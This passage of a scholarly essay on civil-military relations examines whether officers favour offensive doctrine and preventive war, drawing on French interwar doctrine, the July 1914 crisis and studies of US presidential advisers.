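All of this evidence comes from the United States, where civilian control is strong and most wars have been far from home. The fivefold gap in the survey also concerns humanitarian missions, which many officers regard as a distraction from real war. Feaver and Gelpi observe that veterans typically support more traditional missions, such as defending the country. An officer who opposes sending troops to a famine may well want to keep them available for a war with China.

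### How reluctant officers resist

American officers must obey lawful orders, but they have many ways to influence which orders they get. One is speaking to the public. In October 1992, less than four weeks before a presidential election, General Powell published an article in the *New York Times* against calls for limited military action in Bosnia. Officers can also go to sympathetic members of Congress, leak documents, or threaten to resign.

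Officers can also resist a mission less visibly, by delaying it. During the genocide in Rwanda in 1994, the Pentagon spent weeks settling the terms for supplying 60 armored vehicles to United Nations troops. Officers may also accept a mission and then narrow it. When the Clinton administration prepared to send peacekeepers to Bosnia in 1995, the military agreed to go but resisted doing police work and hunting war criminals.

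Officers' most effective way to resist an intervention may be to control the options civilians are given. Few civilians can check whether a mission needs 20,000 troops or 200,000, so a high enough estimate can end the discussion. Ridgway's estimate of seven to twelve divisions may well have been honest, but a president would have struggled to detect an inflated one.

Officers can use the same methods to get a bigger war. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, asked for about 40,000 more troops. His confidential assessment reached the press in September, and he rejected a smaller effort in a speech in London on October 1. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs tried to keep a plan for only 20,000 troops from reaching the White House. Petraeus, by then McChrystal's superior, supported the larger request. Obama eventually sent 30,000.

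### When "all or nothing" means all

Officers who advise a president to fight with full force or stay out are trying to rule out limited force. Suppose a president most prefers a limited strike, values staying out at 0.5, and values all-out war at 0.4. If the officers convince the president that a limited strike would fail, the president stays out. But if staying out is worth only 0.3, because a rival is growing stronger and the president fears what will follow, the same advice leads to all-out war.

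In 1954 Eisenhower's second choice was to stay out of Indochina. He thought losing it would be bad but tolerable, and the Army's estimates made the large war look worse than it had before. If he had thought the loss intolerable, the chiefs' advice would have favored war with China and the use of atomic weapons.

All-or-nothing advice is therefore most likely to prevent wars that a government can safely stay out of, as it could with most of the interventions that Americans argued about after Vietnam. Supporters of preventive war, however, believe that waiting is too dangerous. Officers could still restrain a government that believes this by giving it a frank estimate of the casualties and expense of a large war. But if they say only that limited force won't work, they may help persuade it to fight the large war.

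## The view that politics and culture shape what soldiers prefer

Posen and Huntington disagree about what officers want, but both infer it from the nature of the job and so expect officers in different countries to want much the same thing. Other scholars think an army has no fixed preference between attack and defense, and that its preference depends on domestic political conflict, its officers' beliefs about war, and the enemy it faces. Their strongest example is the French army between the world wars, which had a defensive doctrine, contrary to Posen's organizational argument.

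### How the French army gave up the offensive

Elizabeth Kier's chapter in Katzenstein's *The Culture of National Security* (1996) traces the French doctrine to a dispute over how long conscripts should serve. The Left feared that men who spent years in barracks would obey their officers even against the republic. The Right remembered the workers' revolt of 1848 and the Paris Commune of 1871, and wanted soldiers who would put down the next uprising. Both sides thought a short term was enough to teach a man to use his weapons, so the dispute was about obedience and had little to do with the German army. A center-left coalition that won control of parliament in 1924 cut service to one year in 1928. The Socialist leader Léon Blum warned that a longer term would endanger "republican liberties".

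The officers resisted the cut, and once they had lost, they decided that their army could no longer attack. They believed an offensive took skill and daring that only long-serving professionals had, while conscripts could fight only "methodically", in operations that commanders ran to a strict timetable. General Maxime Weygand doubted that short-service troops could even handle modern equipment. In 1929 France's war plans became plainly defensive.

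In Kier's account, parliament limited service to one year, but the officers' own beliefs led them to respond with a defensive doctrine. She calls such beliefs an army's organizational culture, meaning the assumptions, values and formal knowledge its members share. One-year service did not make a defensive doctrine necessary. The German army had used reservists successfully in its opening attacks of 1914, and Napoleon had conquered much of Europe with a mass army.

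The slaughter at Verdun does not fully explain the French army's turn to defense, because its officers still disagreed about defense after the First World War. For most of the 1920s they planned to invade Germany and cut it in two, and Marshal Foch and several other generals wanted fortifications mainly as a base for attacks. France is a hard case for the claim that armies always want the offensive, because its army leaned toward attack and then gave it up without being ordered to. The army had a motive to keep an offensive doctrine, since it distrusted its government and wanted autonomy. It also knew about armored warfare and had money. In 1936 the chief of staff, Maurice Gamelin, asked for nine billion francs, and the left-wing Popular Front government gave him fourteen billion.

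Charles de Gaulle called for an offensive doctrine in the 1930s. He wanted a professional force of 100,000 soldiers in seven armored divisions, with each soldier serving six years. He knew parliament would never accept a professional force, but he would not propose using conscripts instead. One left-wing writer asked when the leader of such a force would march on Paris. De Gaulle's superiors objected that the force would drain the conscript army of its professionals. After he took his case to a politician, they dropped him from the promotion list.

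*Different Threats, Different Militaries* (2018) argues that authoritarian regimes at risk of a coup tend to avoid the practices that make an army good at fighting, because a more capable army could more easily overthrow them. A party's place on the political spectrum does not predict which kind of army it will fear. American labor leaders distrusted the part-time militia, which state governments used to break strikes, and the American Left later preferred a professional army.

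### Posen's explanation of the same army

Posen explains the French doctrine by the balance of power. In his account, France was weaker than Germany and needed British help, so it chose a defensive doctrine to avoid looking bellicose to the British. Kier objects that nobody has produced evidence of this motive, and that France was willing to annoy Britain, for instance by occupying the Ruhr. She also points out that French planners meant to draw the Germans into Belgium so that they would threaten the British Isles. This plan shows little concern for British approval, but a government desperate for British troops might also adopt it, so it supports Posen's explanation about as much as Kier's objection.

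Her better argument is that the plans turned defensive four years before Hitler took power, and that the army repeatedly linked the change to the shorter term of service. French weakness could also justify either doctrine. In the 1920s officials argued that France had to attack and win quickly because Germany would win a long war. A decade later they argued that France could win only a long war, once its allies had arrived.

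France's military position was changing along with conscription. French troops left the Rhineland in 1930, which would have made an invasion of Germany harder to launch. Soldiers and politicians may also have disagreed less than Kier suggests. Porch (2022), in *France in the Age of Total War*, quotes the historian Klaus-Jürgen Müller's judgment that the two generally agreed on security policy, which rested on a fortified border, alliances and universal conscription. But Porch supports Kier's claim that the army feared the Left. During the retreat of June 1940, Weygand announced that the communist leader Maurice Thorez had seized power in Paris, although Thorez was in Moscow.

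France's defensive planning also affected the advice its leaders got. When Hitler sent troops into the demilitarized Rhineland in March 1936, Gamelin had no plan for a limited response and told the government it would have to mobilize fully or do nothing. The army staff estimated German strength at 295,000 troops by counting police, labor units and Nazi paramilitaries, although French intelligence rated the French army as stronger. Porch thinks Gamelin insisted on full mobilization because he did not want to act, and adds that neither the politicians nor the public did either. American generals later used the same all-or-nothing argument, but Gamelin used it when Germany was still weak and getting stronger, which is when the case for preventive war is strongest.

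### Did French officers believe what they said about conscripts?

Officers who wanted longer service had an obvious reason to disparage short-service troops, so their complaints might have been a bargaining tactic. Kier concludes that they were sincere, because French commanders acted on the same belief in 1914 to their own disadvantage. They had intelligence that Germany would put reservists in its front line, but dismissed it because they could not imagine such troops leading an attack. As a result, they underestimated the German offensive by at least 680,000 men.

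Kiesling (2010), in *Strategic Thinking*, gives a reason to doubt this. In 1911 General Victor Michel proposed pairing French reserve regiments with active ones to cover the Belgian border, and the army's senior council unanimously rejected the idea. One member said there was "nothing to consider". Kiesling thinks the generals were avoiding a problem they could not solve. If so, a low opinion of reservists, including German ones, was convenient for them, and the mistake is weaker evidence of an honest belief.

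The peace talks at Versailles offer better evidence. France wanted Germany to have a conscript army, and one French officer said he would rather face a fairly large force without properly trained officers than a smaller force with proven officers. The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, wanted Germany to have a volunteer army, because conscription would give it two million trained men in ten years. A French officer who only wanted longer service at home would have had no reason to want a large army for Germany.

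### The British army and the two air forces

The British army's case is in one way easier to interpret than the French army's, because it isn't complicated by a fight over conscription. The British army was the poorest of the three services and had led the development of mechanized warfare in the 1920s. Politicians left its doctrine alone. An offensive doctrine would have given it an argument for more money, but it adopted a defensive one and sidelined the officers who wanted to attack with massed tanks. The army's leaders may have been realistic about funding, since Porch notes that Neville Chamberlain, who ran the Treasury from 1931, fiercely opposed a big expansion of the army. But that doesn't explain why civilians had to press all three services to ask for larger budgets in the mid-1930s.

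The air forces differed from each other too. The Royal Air Force continued to favor strategic bombing long after its independence was safe. French airmen had to fight much harder for independence, and bombing was their best argument for it, yet they endorsed it only halfheartedly. Kier attributes this difference to culture. Porch's account suggests a simpler reason, that the French army was a stronger rival. The law that made the air force independent in 1934 still placed it under an army general in wartime. In 1937 Gamelin threatened to create his own air corps, and the air minister conceded that the air force had to support ground troops.

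### Why other armies changed their doctrine

Studies of other armies are mostly about why doctrine changes, not whether it is offensive. They still help to show whether the army's interests, the enemy or politicians shape doctrine.

For the Soviet Union, the enemy's doctrine seems to have mattered most. Zisk, in *Engaging the Enemy* (1993), finds that Soviet officers reacted to changes in American and NATO doctrine, creating a doctrine race alongside the arms race. Civilians became important under Mikhail Gorbachev, who adopted a policy of "defensive defense". If officers are as attached to the offensive as Posen thinks, this policy should have caused a bitter fight. Zisk argues that civilian intervention need not cause one, and that Gorbachev's government took care to include the officers' views.

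Avant (1994), in *Political Institutions and Military Change*, gives civilians a larger role. She compares the British army in the Boer War and in Malaya with the US Army in Vietnam, and assumes that officers do what politicians want when they expect a reward for it. The British army adapted fairly easily and the American army did not, which she attributes to their different systems of government. British officers answer to one cabinet, while American officers answer to both a president and Congress and can look to one for help against the other. In her account, officers pursue their own interests, but politicians largely decide what those interests are.

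In *Understanding Military Doctrinal Change During Peacetime*, Gallo (2018) counts five changes in US Army doctrine between the Second World War and September 2001. Only the change in the 1960s came in wartime.

| Doctrine | Date | Main concern | Depth of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentomic | 1950s | Nuclear battlefield | Fundamental |
| Counterinsurgency | 1960s | Irregular war | More in principle than in practice |
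| Active Defense | 1976 | Soviet attack in Europe | Fundamental |
| AirLand Battle | 1982, revised 1986 | Soviet attack in Europe | Fundamental |
| Full-Dimensional and Full-Spectrum Operations | 1993 and 2001 | Many kinds of operation | More in principle than in practice |

Gallo, who also studied the Marine Corps, concludes that outside threats were the main cause of change and that civilian intervention was neither necessary nor sufficient. But he also finds that services try to monopolize one kind of warfare. A service's response to threats is hard to separate from its efforts to protect its role. After 1945 the Marines planned to land troops by helicopter because an atomic bomb could destroy a fleet massed off a beach, but they were also fighting to keep their role during a reorganization of the armed forces.

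His results fit Avant's better than they first appear to. The Army made deep changes to prepare for the large conventional war it preferred, but only superficial ones for the irregular wars that civilians wanted it to take seriously. A threat may be enough to change doctrine in ways officers already favor, while civilians need rewards to get officers to accept other changes.

Organizational interest is clearest late in the Cold War and after it. Miller (2005), in *Defense Policy and Doctrinal Insulation*, finds that foreign threats explain much of the Army's doctrine in the first half of the Cold War, but that the Army later used doctrine to protect itself from shifting defense policies. Fay (2016), in *Exploring the Politics of Military Doctrine*, writes that when the Soviet threat disappeared, the services accepted a 25 percent cut in size partly to avoid deeper changes. Doctrine changed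 less than it would have if it simply followed the threat.

Miller also argues that Kier's theory does not fit the United States, where both parties held similar views of the army's role. This is less of an objection than it seems. She expects domestic quarrels to drive military policy only where politicians disagree about what the army is for. Where they agree, as in Britain, she expects the army's own culture to matter more and civilians to pay more attention to foreign threats. (Taylor Fravel's theory of Chinese strategy also gives political unity a large role.)

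### Telling culture and organizational interest apart

Defenders of the organizational view can accept most of Kier's history. Culture may explain why French officers thought conscripts could not attack, but not why they had wanted to attack in 1914 and again in the 1920s. They can argue that armies keep returning to the offensive because they want autonomy and predictable operations, while politics and culture determine which doctrine a particular army picks.

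But a defensive doctrine can also satisfy an army's desire for certainty and autonomy. French officers planned their methodical battle in minute detail, and Kier notes that Posen himself thought it appealed to them because it reduced uncertainty. She adds, crediting Scott Sagan, that a foreign ministry is more likely to interfere with an invasion than with the defense of a border. She also says that the French army accepted the defensive doctrine partly because it came with a small professional force that the army could run largely by itself, so in France the desire for autonomy favored defense.

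The two explanations make different predictions about an army that turned defensive under some constraint that is later removed. Suppose a government lengthens military service, raises the budget and leaves doctrine to the officers, while the enemy stays about as strong as before. If organizational interest is the main cause, most armies should move back toward attack, whatever their traditions. If culture is the main cause, only armies whose officers already believed in attack should do so. Researchers would have to establish those beliefs from older training manuals and academy courses, because if they inferred an army's culture from its doctrine, the cultural explanation would fit any result.

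In 1935 France restored two-year service, the minimum Weygand had implied in 1932, and the next year the army got its extra five billion francs. But its doctrine stayed defensive, and an article in Small Wars Journal recounts that the officers who wrote the 1936 manual saw no need for a new approach to command. This counts against the organizational view, and it is awkward for Kier too, since the limit she blames had been relaxed. However, Germany was rearming fast by then, so the officers may have judged that an attack would fail.

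The US Army, by contrast, moved toward the offensive. Many of its officers disliked Active Defense because it included little on maneuver or counterattack, and within six years they had replaced it with AirLand Battle, which called for seizing the initiative and striking deep behind the enemy's front. The Army still faced Soviet forces in Europe, and the new doctrine came largely from its own schools, journals and planning staffs, which War on the Rocks treats as a model of change from within. The organizational view predicts this, but an army with an aggressive culture would have done the same. Separating the two explanations would require comparing many armies, including some that had never valued attack highly.

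## Did offensive plans and mobilization bring on war in 1914?

Snyder and Van Evera both built their theories on the First World War, so the organizational view ought to be strongest there. By 1914 machine guns, barbed wire and accurate rifles had made attacking very deadly for the attacker. Snyder's article *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984* (1984) starts from the puzzle that weapons favoring defenders should have made Europe stable, but its armies planned to attack anyway, so every government feared invasion.

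### Three plans to attack

Germany expected to fight France and Russia at once. Under the Schlieffen Plan, named after the chief of the General Staff until 1906, most of the army would march through Belgium, beat France within weeks, and then cross Germany by rail to meet the slower Russians. The elder Moltke, chief until 1888, had planned to stay on the defensive against France and make a limited attack in the east, and Van Evera thinks Germany should have kept his plan. In *The Ideology of the Offensive*, Snyder attributes the change to how the General Staff saw its job. Its prestige came from the quick victories of 1866 and 1870, and officers who advised a long defensive war would have been admitting that they could not win quickly again.

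France's Plan XVII, which Joffre introduced in 1913, was mainly a scheme for assembling the army near the German border, and he firmly intended to attack from there. Snyder traces the French preference for attack to domestic politics. After the Dreyfus affair, in which the army convicted a Jewish officer of treason on false evidence, republican governments tried to bring the officer corps under control and cut military service to two years. Officers answered that only long-serving troops could attack, so an offensive doctrine also supported their case for the kind of army they wanted.

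Some of the military reasoning was bad. Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied commander, calculated that if 2,000 attackers faced 1,000 defenders and everyone fired once a minute, the attackers would fire 1,000 more bullets a minute. With rifles that fired ten times as fast, they would fire 10,000 more. He left out that the defenders would be shooting from trenches at men crossing open ground.

Russia planned to attack Germany and Austria-Hungary at the same time, with too few troops to do both well. Snyder attributes this to a compromise between staff officers who worried most about Germany and commanders in Kiev who wanted to fight Austria. But Russia also had a good strategic reason. It had promised France an early attack on East Prussia, and if Germany meant to beat its enemies one at a time, Russia could not safely wait while Germany fought France.

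In Snyder's account, three armies adopted the same doctrine for three different reasons. This is a bit of a coincidence, and copying may partly explain it. Russia's war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, said in 1909 that Russia's enemies were preparing rapid and decisive blows and that Russia must follow their example. An army with no organizational bias could have reasoned the same way.

### From 28 July to 4 August

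On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. With German support, Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July. Russia secretly began preliminary military measures two days later.

| Date | Main decisions |
|---|---|
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia. Russia announces a partial mobilization, against Austria-Hungary only. |
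| 29 July | The tsar approves general mobilization, then withdraws the order and allows only the partial one. |
| 30 July | Germany's chancellor urges Austria-Hungary to negotiate. The tsar orders general mobilization after all. |
| 31 July | Germany begins preliminary mobilization and sends ultimatums to Russia and France. |
| 1 August | France and Germany order full mobilization. Germany declares war on Russia and enters Luxembourg. |
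| 2 August | Germany demands passage through Belgium. |
| 3 August | Germany declares war on France. |
| 4 August | German troops enter Belgium and head for Liège. Britain declares war. |

Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, wanted a partial mobilization to warn Austria-Hungary. The generals did not tell him that they had no plan for one until after the government had announced it. They said that improvising would disrupt the railway timetables and hamper any later mobilization against Germany. This left Russia's leaders to choose between mobilizing against both countries and backing down. Van Evera thinks the officers probably avoided preparing a partial plan because they considered it dangerous and feared that civilians might use it. Some historians believe the generals also exaggerated the difficulties, though others disagree.

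German mobilization was unlike the others because it included an attack. The Russian and French armies could assemble and wait, but the German army had to capture the Belgian railway junction at Liège, with its bridges and tunnels intact, before the Belgians could prepare to defend it, so special units had to cross the border almost at once. The General Staff kept this plan so secret that Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg did not know about it, and the Kaiser may not have known either. As a result, Bethmann Hollweg could hardly judge how long he had left to negotiate before the army invaded neutral Belgium.

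On the afternoon of 1 August, just after the Kaiser signed the mobilization order, a telegram arrived from his ambassador in London. It seemed to say that Britain would keep France out of the war if Germany did not attack France. The Kaiser was delighted and told the younger Moltke, his chief of staff, to send the whole army east. Moltke refused. In Barbara Tuchman's version, which Van Evera quotes, he replied that "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised" and that the Kaiser would end up with a disorganized mob. Later that night London made clear that there was no such offer, and the Kaiser let the western advance go ahead.

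Moltke's answer was more or less true that day, but he was partly responsible for that. The General Staff had kept an alternative plan for an eastern deployment up to date until he dropped it in 1913. After the war Hermann von Staab, a railway general, published a book arguing that the army could still have sent much of its strength east. In any case, the Kaiser was not choosing between war and peace that afternoon. Germany declared war on Russia the same evening, and an eastern deployment would only have kept the war away from France and Belgium, at least at first.

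### Windows and first moves

Van Evera argues that belief in the offensive made each of these decisions more dangerous. If a slightly larger army can overrun its neighbor, mobilizing a few days earlier looks decisive. Joffre told the French cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day of delay. Bethmann thought that if Germany lagged behind Russia, East and West Prussia would be at Russia's mercy.

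Van Evera compares these fears with the lead a country could actually gain by starting in secret, which was at most two to four days. Rivals detected most secret measures within about 6 to 18 hours and responded within a day or two. Officials spoke as if one to three days mattered, so a secret start looked worthwhile. Russia, France and Germany each tried to hide at least one of their moves.

He concludes only that the war was preemptive "in some modest measure", and even this may overstate the case, because governments desperate to move first would hardly have acted as these did. France delayed full mobilization until Germany had sent its ultimatums, and Russia publicly announced its partial mobilization. Prussia's war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, thought Germany could start mobilizing two or three days after Russia and still finish first, though at other times he favored preemption.

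His argument about windows is stronger. Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 percent over four years and to build railways toward the German border. Gottlieb von Jagow, Germany's foreign secretary, wrote in July 1914 that in a few years Russia would be ready to crush Germany with its numbers. He added that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany should not shirk a conflict if one arose. Such a forecast is frightening only to someone who thinks large armies can conquer well-defended countries. German leaders would have had less reason to fear the Russian army of 1917 if they had understood how strong their own defenses could be.

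### Officers who wanted war sooner

German officers had been asking for war for years, and Van Evera lists instances in 1905, 1909, 1912 and 1914. At a meeting with the Kaiser on 8 December 1912, Moltke called for an early war, while Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz asked for a delay of eighteen months because the fleet was not ready. Both men were thinking about the readiness of their own service, as the organizational view would predict, but this led only Moltke to want war at once. Jagow later said that in May 1914 Moltke had asked him to aim his policy at provoking a war soon, while Germany could still win.

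Germany did not go to war in 1905, 1909 or 1912, so the officers' wishes alone were not enough. By 1914 leading civilians were repeating the officers' argument. In 1918 Bethmann said that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war", and mentioned the military's claim that Germany could still fight without being defeated, but not in two years. By then he had a strong motive to share the blame with the generals, and the historians Hew Strachan and Thomas Otte deny that he was thinking about preventive war at all in 1914. But Jagow used much the same reasoning in his letter, which he wrote before the war began.

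Officers elsewhere talked like this too. The historian Marc Trachtenberg gives examples in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), a forum on the war's origins. General Édouard de Castelnau, the second-ranking officer in the French army, told his government during the crisis that there would never be a better occasion strategically, but privately he thought the army would be better prepared in a year. Sukhomlinov said in 1912 that war would bring Russia nothing but good, yet in July 1914 he made sure through informal channels that Sazonov knew how weak Russia was. What officers said in official meetings therefore may not reflect what they believed.

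Snyder (2014), in *Better Now Than Later*, asks why all the continental great powers saw 1914 as a favorable moment for war. He thinks this shows the limits of rationalist theories such as Fearon's, because the balance of power could hardly have been about to shift against every power.

Stephen Schuker, another historian in the forum, thinks the parallels are superficial. As Jervis summarizes his reply, preventive thinking in France and Russia was largely confined to the military, which had little power there, whereas in Germany it reached the people who governed. If Schuker is right, the countries differed less in what their officers wanted than in whether civilians could refuse them. The French president, Raymond Poincaré, complicates this account. He wrote on 6 August that the worst outcome would be for Germany to accept American mediation, because he feared it would remain as powerful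 as ever. But the war had already started by then, and he was confident of winning it.

### Were the statesmen trapped?

Tuchman wrote that heads of state tried to back away from war but that military schedules dragged them forward. Levy (1986), in *Organizational Routines and the Causes of War*, examined more broadly how an army's routines can contribute to war. Leaders may find that nobody has prepared the option they want, as the Kaiser did on 1 August. They may also start a routine without understanding where it leads, though Trachtenberg's evidence counts mainly against this second possibility.

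Trachtenberg argues that the Russians must have understood the risk of their early measures, since they hid them. They knew that Germany could not let them prepare for long without losing its chance to beat France first. General Sergei Dobrorolsky, who ran the Russian army's mobilization section, later wrote that the war was already decided after 24 July and that the telegrams between the governments were only for show. Trachtenberg finds this too extreme, but it suggests that Dobrorolsky did not see the war as an accident.

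Mobilization also helped start serious negotiations. For most of the crisis, German leaders assumed that Russia was bluffing. When Bethmann learned of Russia's partial mobilization on 29 July, he changed course, and at 3 a.m. the next day he demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated solution. By then Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, was offering to get Austria-Hungary every possible satisfaction if it agreed to mediation. Trachtenberg accepts that Russia's general mobilization cut these efforts short, but argues that the governments had become interested in a settlement only because the military measures had made war look likely.

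Holger Herwig argues in *Military Doomsday Machine* that small groups of men in each capital chose war deliberately. Levy gives more weight to circumstances. He finds that war was already likely at the time of the assassination, and that leaders had a little room to maneuver, which shrank as the crisis went on.

A military plan can leave a leader few choices even when the leader understands it. Grey later explained that he could not ask Russia not to mobilize, because Germany was readier for war and delay would be a tremendous risk for Russia. Van Evera adds that Grey could not have asked Russia to limit itself to defensive preparations either, because its war plans were offensive and included no purely defensive option.

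### Was there a Schlieffen Plan?

Terence Zuber, a historian and former US Army officer, has argued since 1999 that the Schlieffen Plan never existed. Schlieffen's 1905 memorandum relied on divisions that the army did not have, and Zuber thinks Schlieffen wrote it to argue for a bigger army. In his view, Schlieffen intended to let the French attack and then use the railways to counterattack. Zuber argues that German officers invented the foolproof plan after the war so that they could blame the younger Moltke for spoiling it.

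Most specialists reject this, but Terence Holmes, one of Zuber's main critics, makes a different argument that also counts against Snyder's. According to Michael Belil's article in The Strategy Bridge, Holmes finds that Schlieffen wanted 48.5 corps for the attack on France, which was more than the entire field army and left nothing for the east. Holmes concludes that Schlieffen designed the attack for a war against France alone, and that he insisted on counterattacking in a two-front war. Moltke used the plan for a two-front war with only 34 corps, and trusted surprise and speed to make up the difference.

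If Holmes is right, Snyder blamed the wrong general, but his theory is still fairly well supported. Moltke went ahead with an attack that Schlieffen, who designed it, thought needed over 40 percent more troops. Zuber's argument matters less for the crisis, since the German army marched through Belgium and stormed Liège in 1914, whatever Schlieffen intended in 1905.

### Planners who expected a long war

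A harder problem for Van Evera's argument is that Moltke may never have believed in an easy victory. The political scientist Keir Lieber argued in 2007 that German planners expected a long and costly war and chose it anyway, because they wanted Germany to dominate Europe. If Lieber is right, the planners were not misled by a "cult of the offensive."

Trachtenberg cites similar evidence, much of it from the historian Stig Förster. Moltke warned that a war would leave the German people utterly exhausted even if they won. General Staff studies found that surrounding and destroying the French army was "absolutely unachievable". When Moltke's Austrian counterpart asked him in May 1914 what he would do if he did not succeed in the west and the Russians attacked in the east, Moltke shrugged and said he would do what he could.

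One of Moltke's changes to the plan also suggests that he expected a long war. Schlieffen had planned to cross a corner of the Netherlands, but Moltke decided to leave the Dutch neutral so that Germany could keep importing goods through their ports. This forced his right wing through a narrow gap around Liège, so he had to take the fortress in the first few days. The most urgent step in German mobilization therefore came partly from his fear of a long war.

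Some people in Berlin were more optimistic. The Bavarian ambassador reported during the crisis that the General Staff expected to defeat France within four weeks. Still, Lieber's evidence seriously weakens the idea that German planners generally thought attacking was easy.

It weakens the argument about windows less, because that argument depends on what German leaders thought Russia could do to them by 1917. Moltke doubted that his own army could crush France, yet he did not see how Germany could cope with its enemies once Russia had finished arming. He seems to have doubted mainly his own side's ability to attack. If he had expected Russian attacks to be as difficult as German ones, his case for war in 1914 would have been weaker.

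Snyder's theory fits Lieber's evidence better than Van Evera's does, because it already allows for planners who go ahead with an attack they doubt when they see no alternative. In a passage of his 2014 article that The Strategy Bridge quotes, Snyder also writes that Schlieffen's "unnecessarily demanding plan" was arguably the main cause of the troop shortage that made waiting look so dangerous. On this reading, the General Staff adopted a plan that needed more soldiers than Germany had, then treated the shortage as a reason to fight before it got worse. This is the best argument that military planning helped to cause the war and did not merely affect its timing.

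The historian Niall Ferguson explains the shortage differently. According to Trachtenberg, Ferguson argues that Germany was spending only 3.5 percent of its national income on defense and could have afforded more, but that its political system could not raise the money. The army was also partly to blame. In 1913 the Prussian war ministry turned down some of the expansion the General Staff wanted, partly to avoid commissioning more middle-class officers.

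### What the plans changed

A ready Russian plan for partial mobilization might have made little difference. Van Evera himself writes that Germany apparently decided to attack when it heard about the partial mobilization, before it knew of the general one. This is hard to reconcile with Bethmann's demand for negotiations at 3 a.m. on 30 July, since he was reacting to the same news. If he was sincere, Russia's general mobilization cut off talks that had some chance of success. If he only wanted Russia to look like the aggressor, as the historian Fritz Fischer believed, the talks had little chance anyway.

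A German mobilization plan without the attack on Liège would have mattered more, because the armies could have faced each other while talks continued. But the extra time would have helped only if the governments wanted a settlement. Dale Copeland, writing in Jervis and colleagues' forum, thinks Germany preferred a continental war even to a local punishment of Serbia. If he is right, Germany would probably have fought anyway, perhaps a few weeks later.

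The plans most clearly affected the size of the war. With a workable eastern plan, Germany could have fought Russia without invading Belgium, and Britain would have had a weaker reason to join in. France might still have attacked to help its ally, so a small war was far from guaranteed. Offensive planning probably also made the German government more willing to fight, by making Russia's growth look fatal, though the alliances and the quarrel over Serbia mattered too. The evidence does not support the claim that railway timetables forced Europe into a war that no government was willing to fight.

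Some of the documents that might settle these questions are gone. An air raid in April 1945 destroyed most of the Prussian army's archive in Potsdam, although historians have since found summaries of the deployment plans for 1893 to 1914. Moltke's full papers for 1914 might show what he expected after the first battles and whether his staff could still draw on earlier work on an eastern deployment. To judge Bethmann's sincerity, historians would need a reliable record, made in Berlin on 29 or 30 July, of what he intended to do if Russia stopped at partial mobilization. For Russia, the most useful evidence would be the railway planners' working papers, which could show whether partial mobilization was really impossible, as the generals said.

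## Do officers and civilians give different advice?

Historians of 1914 have to piece together what officers advised from letters, memoirs and surviving papers. American records of the Cold War are much fuller, and political scientists have used them to compare hundreds of advisers. Others have surveyed officers. Very little of this work deals with preventive war, but it tests the broader claim that officers are more hawkish than civilians.

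### State against Defense

In *Informing the Leader*, Schub (2022) studied 61 occasions from the Eisenhower to the Carter presidency when the president and his advisers discussed using force abroad. They range from the unrest in Lebanon in 1958 to chances to strike the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programs. Schub used memos to the president and records of meetings the president attended, which contain 5,404 statements by 176 people.

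Schub tested the idea, associated with Graham Allison, that the policies officials favor follow from their jobs, so that diplomats favor talking and defense officials favor force. Software is bad at measuring this, because a proposal to use conventional weapons is hawkish in most crises but dovish if someone else wants to use nuclear ones. Schub therefore read the records and judged which department took the more aggressive line in each crisis. Defense did in 30 percent of cases and State in 25 percent, while in nearly half there was no real difference.

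Two officials could also swap sides from one decision to the next. In 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird approved of bombing Cambodia and Secretary of State William Rogers opposed it. Three years later Laird opposed sending B-52s against industrial sites in Hanoi and Haiphong, and Rogers consented.

This is decent evidence that working for the Defense Department does not make a civilian hawkish. It is much weaker evidence about officers, because Schub left them out of this comparison. He reasoned that their combat experience and strong views about which missions are suitable might offset any loyalty to their organization. But Posen's theory is about people who have spent their careers in a military service, whereas a defense secretary is usually a politician or executive whom the president chose and can dismiss.

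The sample is also small. The percentages work out to about 18 crises against 15, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction. Schub limits his conclusion to crises, when presidents watch their advisers closely, and thinks departmental interests may matter more at other times. This limit matters for preventive war because a government may debate for years whether to stop a rival's rise, mostly when there is no crisis.

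### Who sounds sure

The other half of Schub's study, which is about information, does include officers. He sorted 475 passages by hand into military topics, such as the size and location of forces, and political ones, such as an enemy's resolve or what would follow a victory. He then trained a program to classify the rest, and its classifications matched his 88 percent of the time. He measured uncertainty by counting words such as "possibility" and "unpredictable".

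The Joint Chiefs and the Defense civilians talked mainly about politics in 21 percent of cases, and State officials did so more than twice as often. State officials also used 18 percent more words expressing uncertainty than the other two groups, plus or minus 14 points. When each side kept to its own subject, the gap was 38 percent, plus or minus 27 points.

Before the United States intervened in the Dominican Republic in 1965, for example, Defense officials were certain that two divisions or fewer could stabilize the country. A State Department official warned that nobody yet knew which side the troops outside the capital would take. Part of this difference in certainty comes from the subject matter, since aerial photographs can show how many missiles an enemy has but not how long it will keep fighting. Schub also argues that State officials better understand what they do not know about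 an enemy's politics, and he finds some evidence that they are slightly more tentative on any subject.

Advice on preventive war would probably divide along the same line. The odds of winning now are largely a military question, while the chance that a stronger rival would attack later is largely a political one, so a president might hear a firm answer to the first and a hedged answer to the second. It isn't clear which way this would push him. Confidence that a raid will succeed makes war more attractive, and vague warnings about the aftermath are easy to discount. Schub thinks President Bush heard too little about postwar Iraq in 2003 because he had sidelined the State Department. Advisers who admit they don't know a rival's intentions could also frighten a president into striking.

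### Hawkish advisers and presidents' decisions

In a larger study, *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, Jost, Kertzer, Schub and colleagues (2024) collected records of 2,685 meetings between presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988 to test whether hawkish advisers lead to more aggressive decisions. They had to estimate how hawkish each of the 1,134 participants was without relying on what that person said in the meetings.

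The study used Cold War surveys of American foreign policy elites, which included 15 questions on matters such as using force to contain communism. A statistical model estimated how the answers varied with a person's background, including party, birth decade, education, combat experience and whether the person was a serving officer. The model then predicted a score for each participant from his or her biography.

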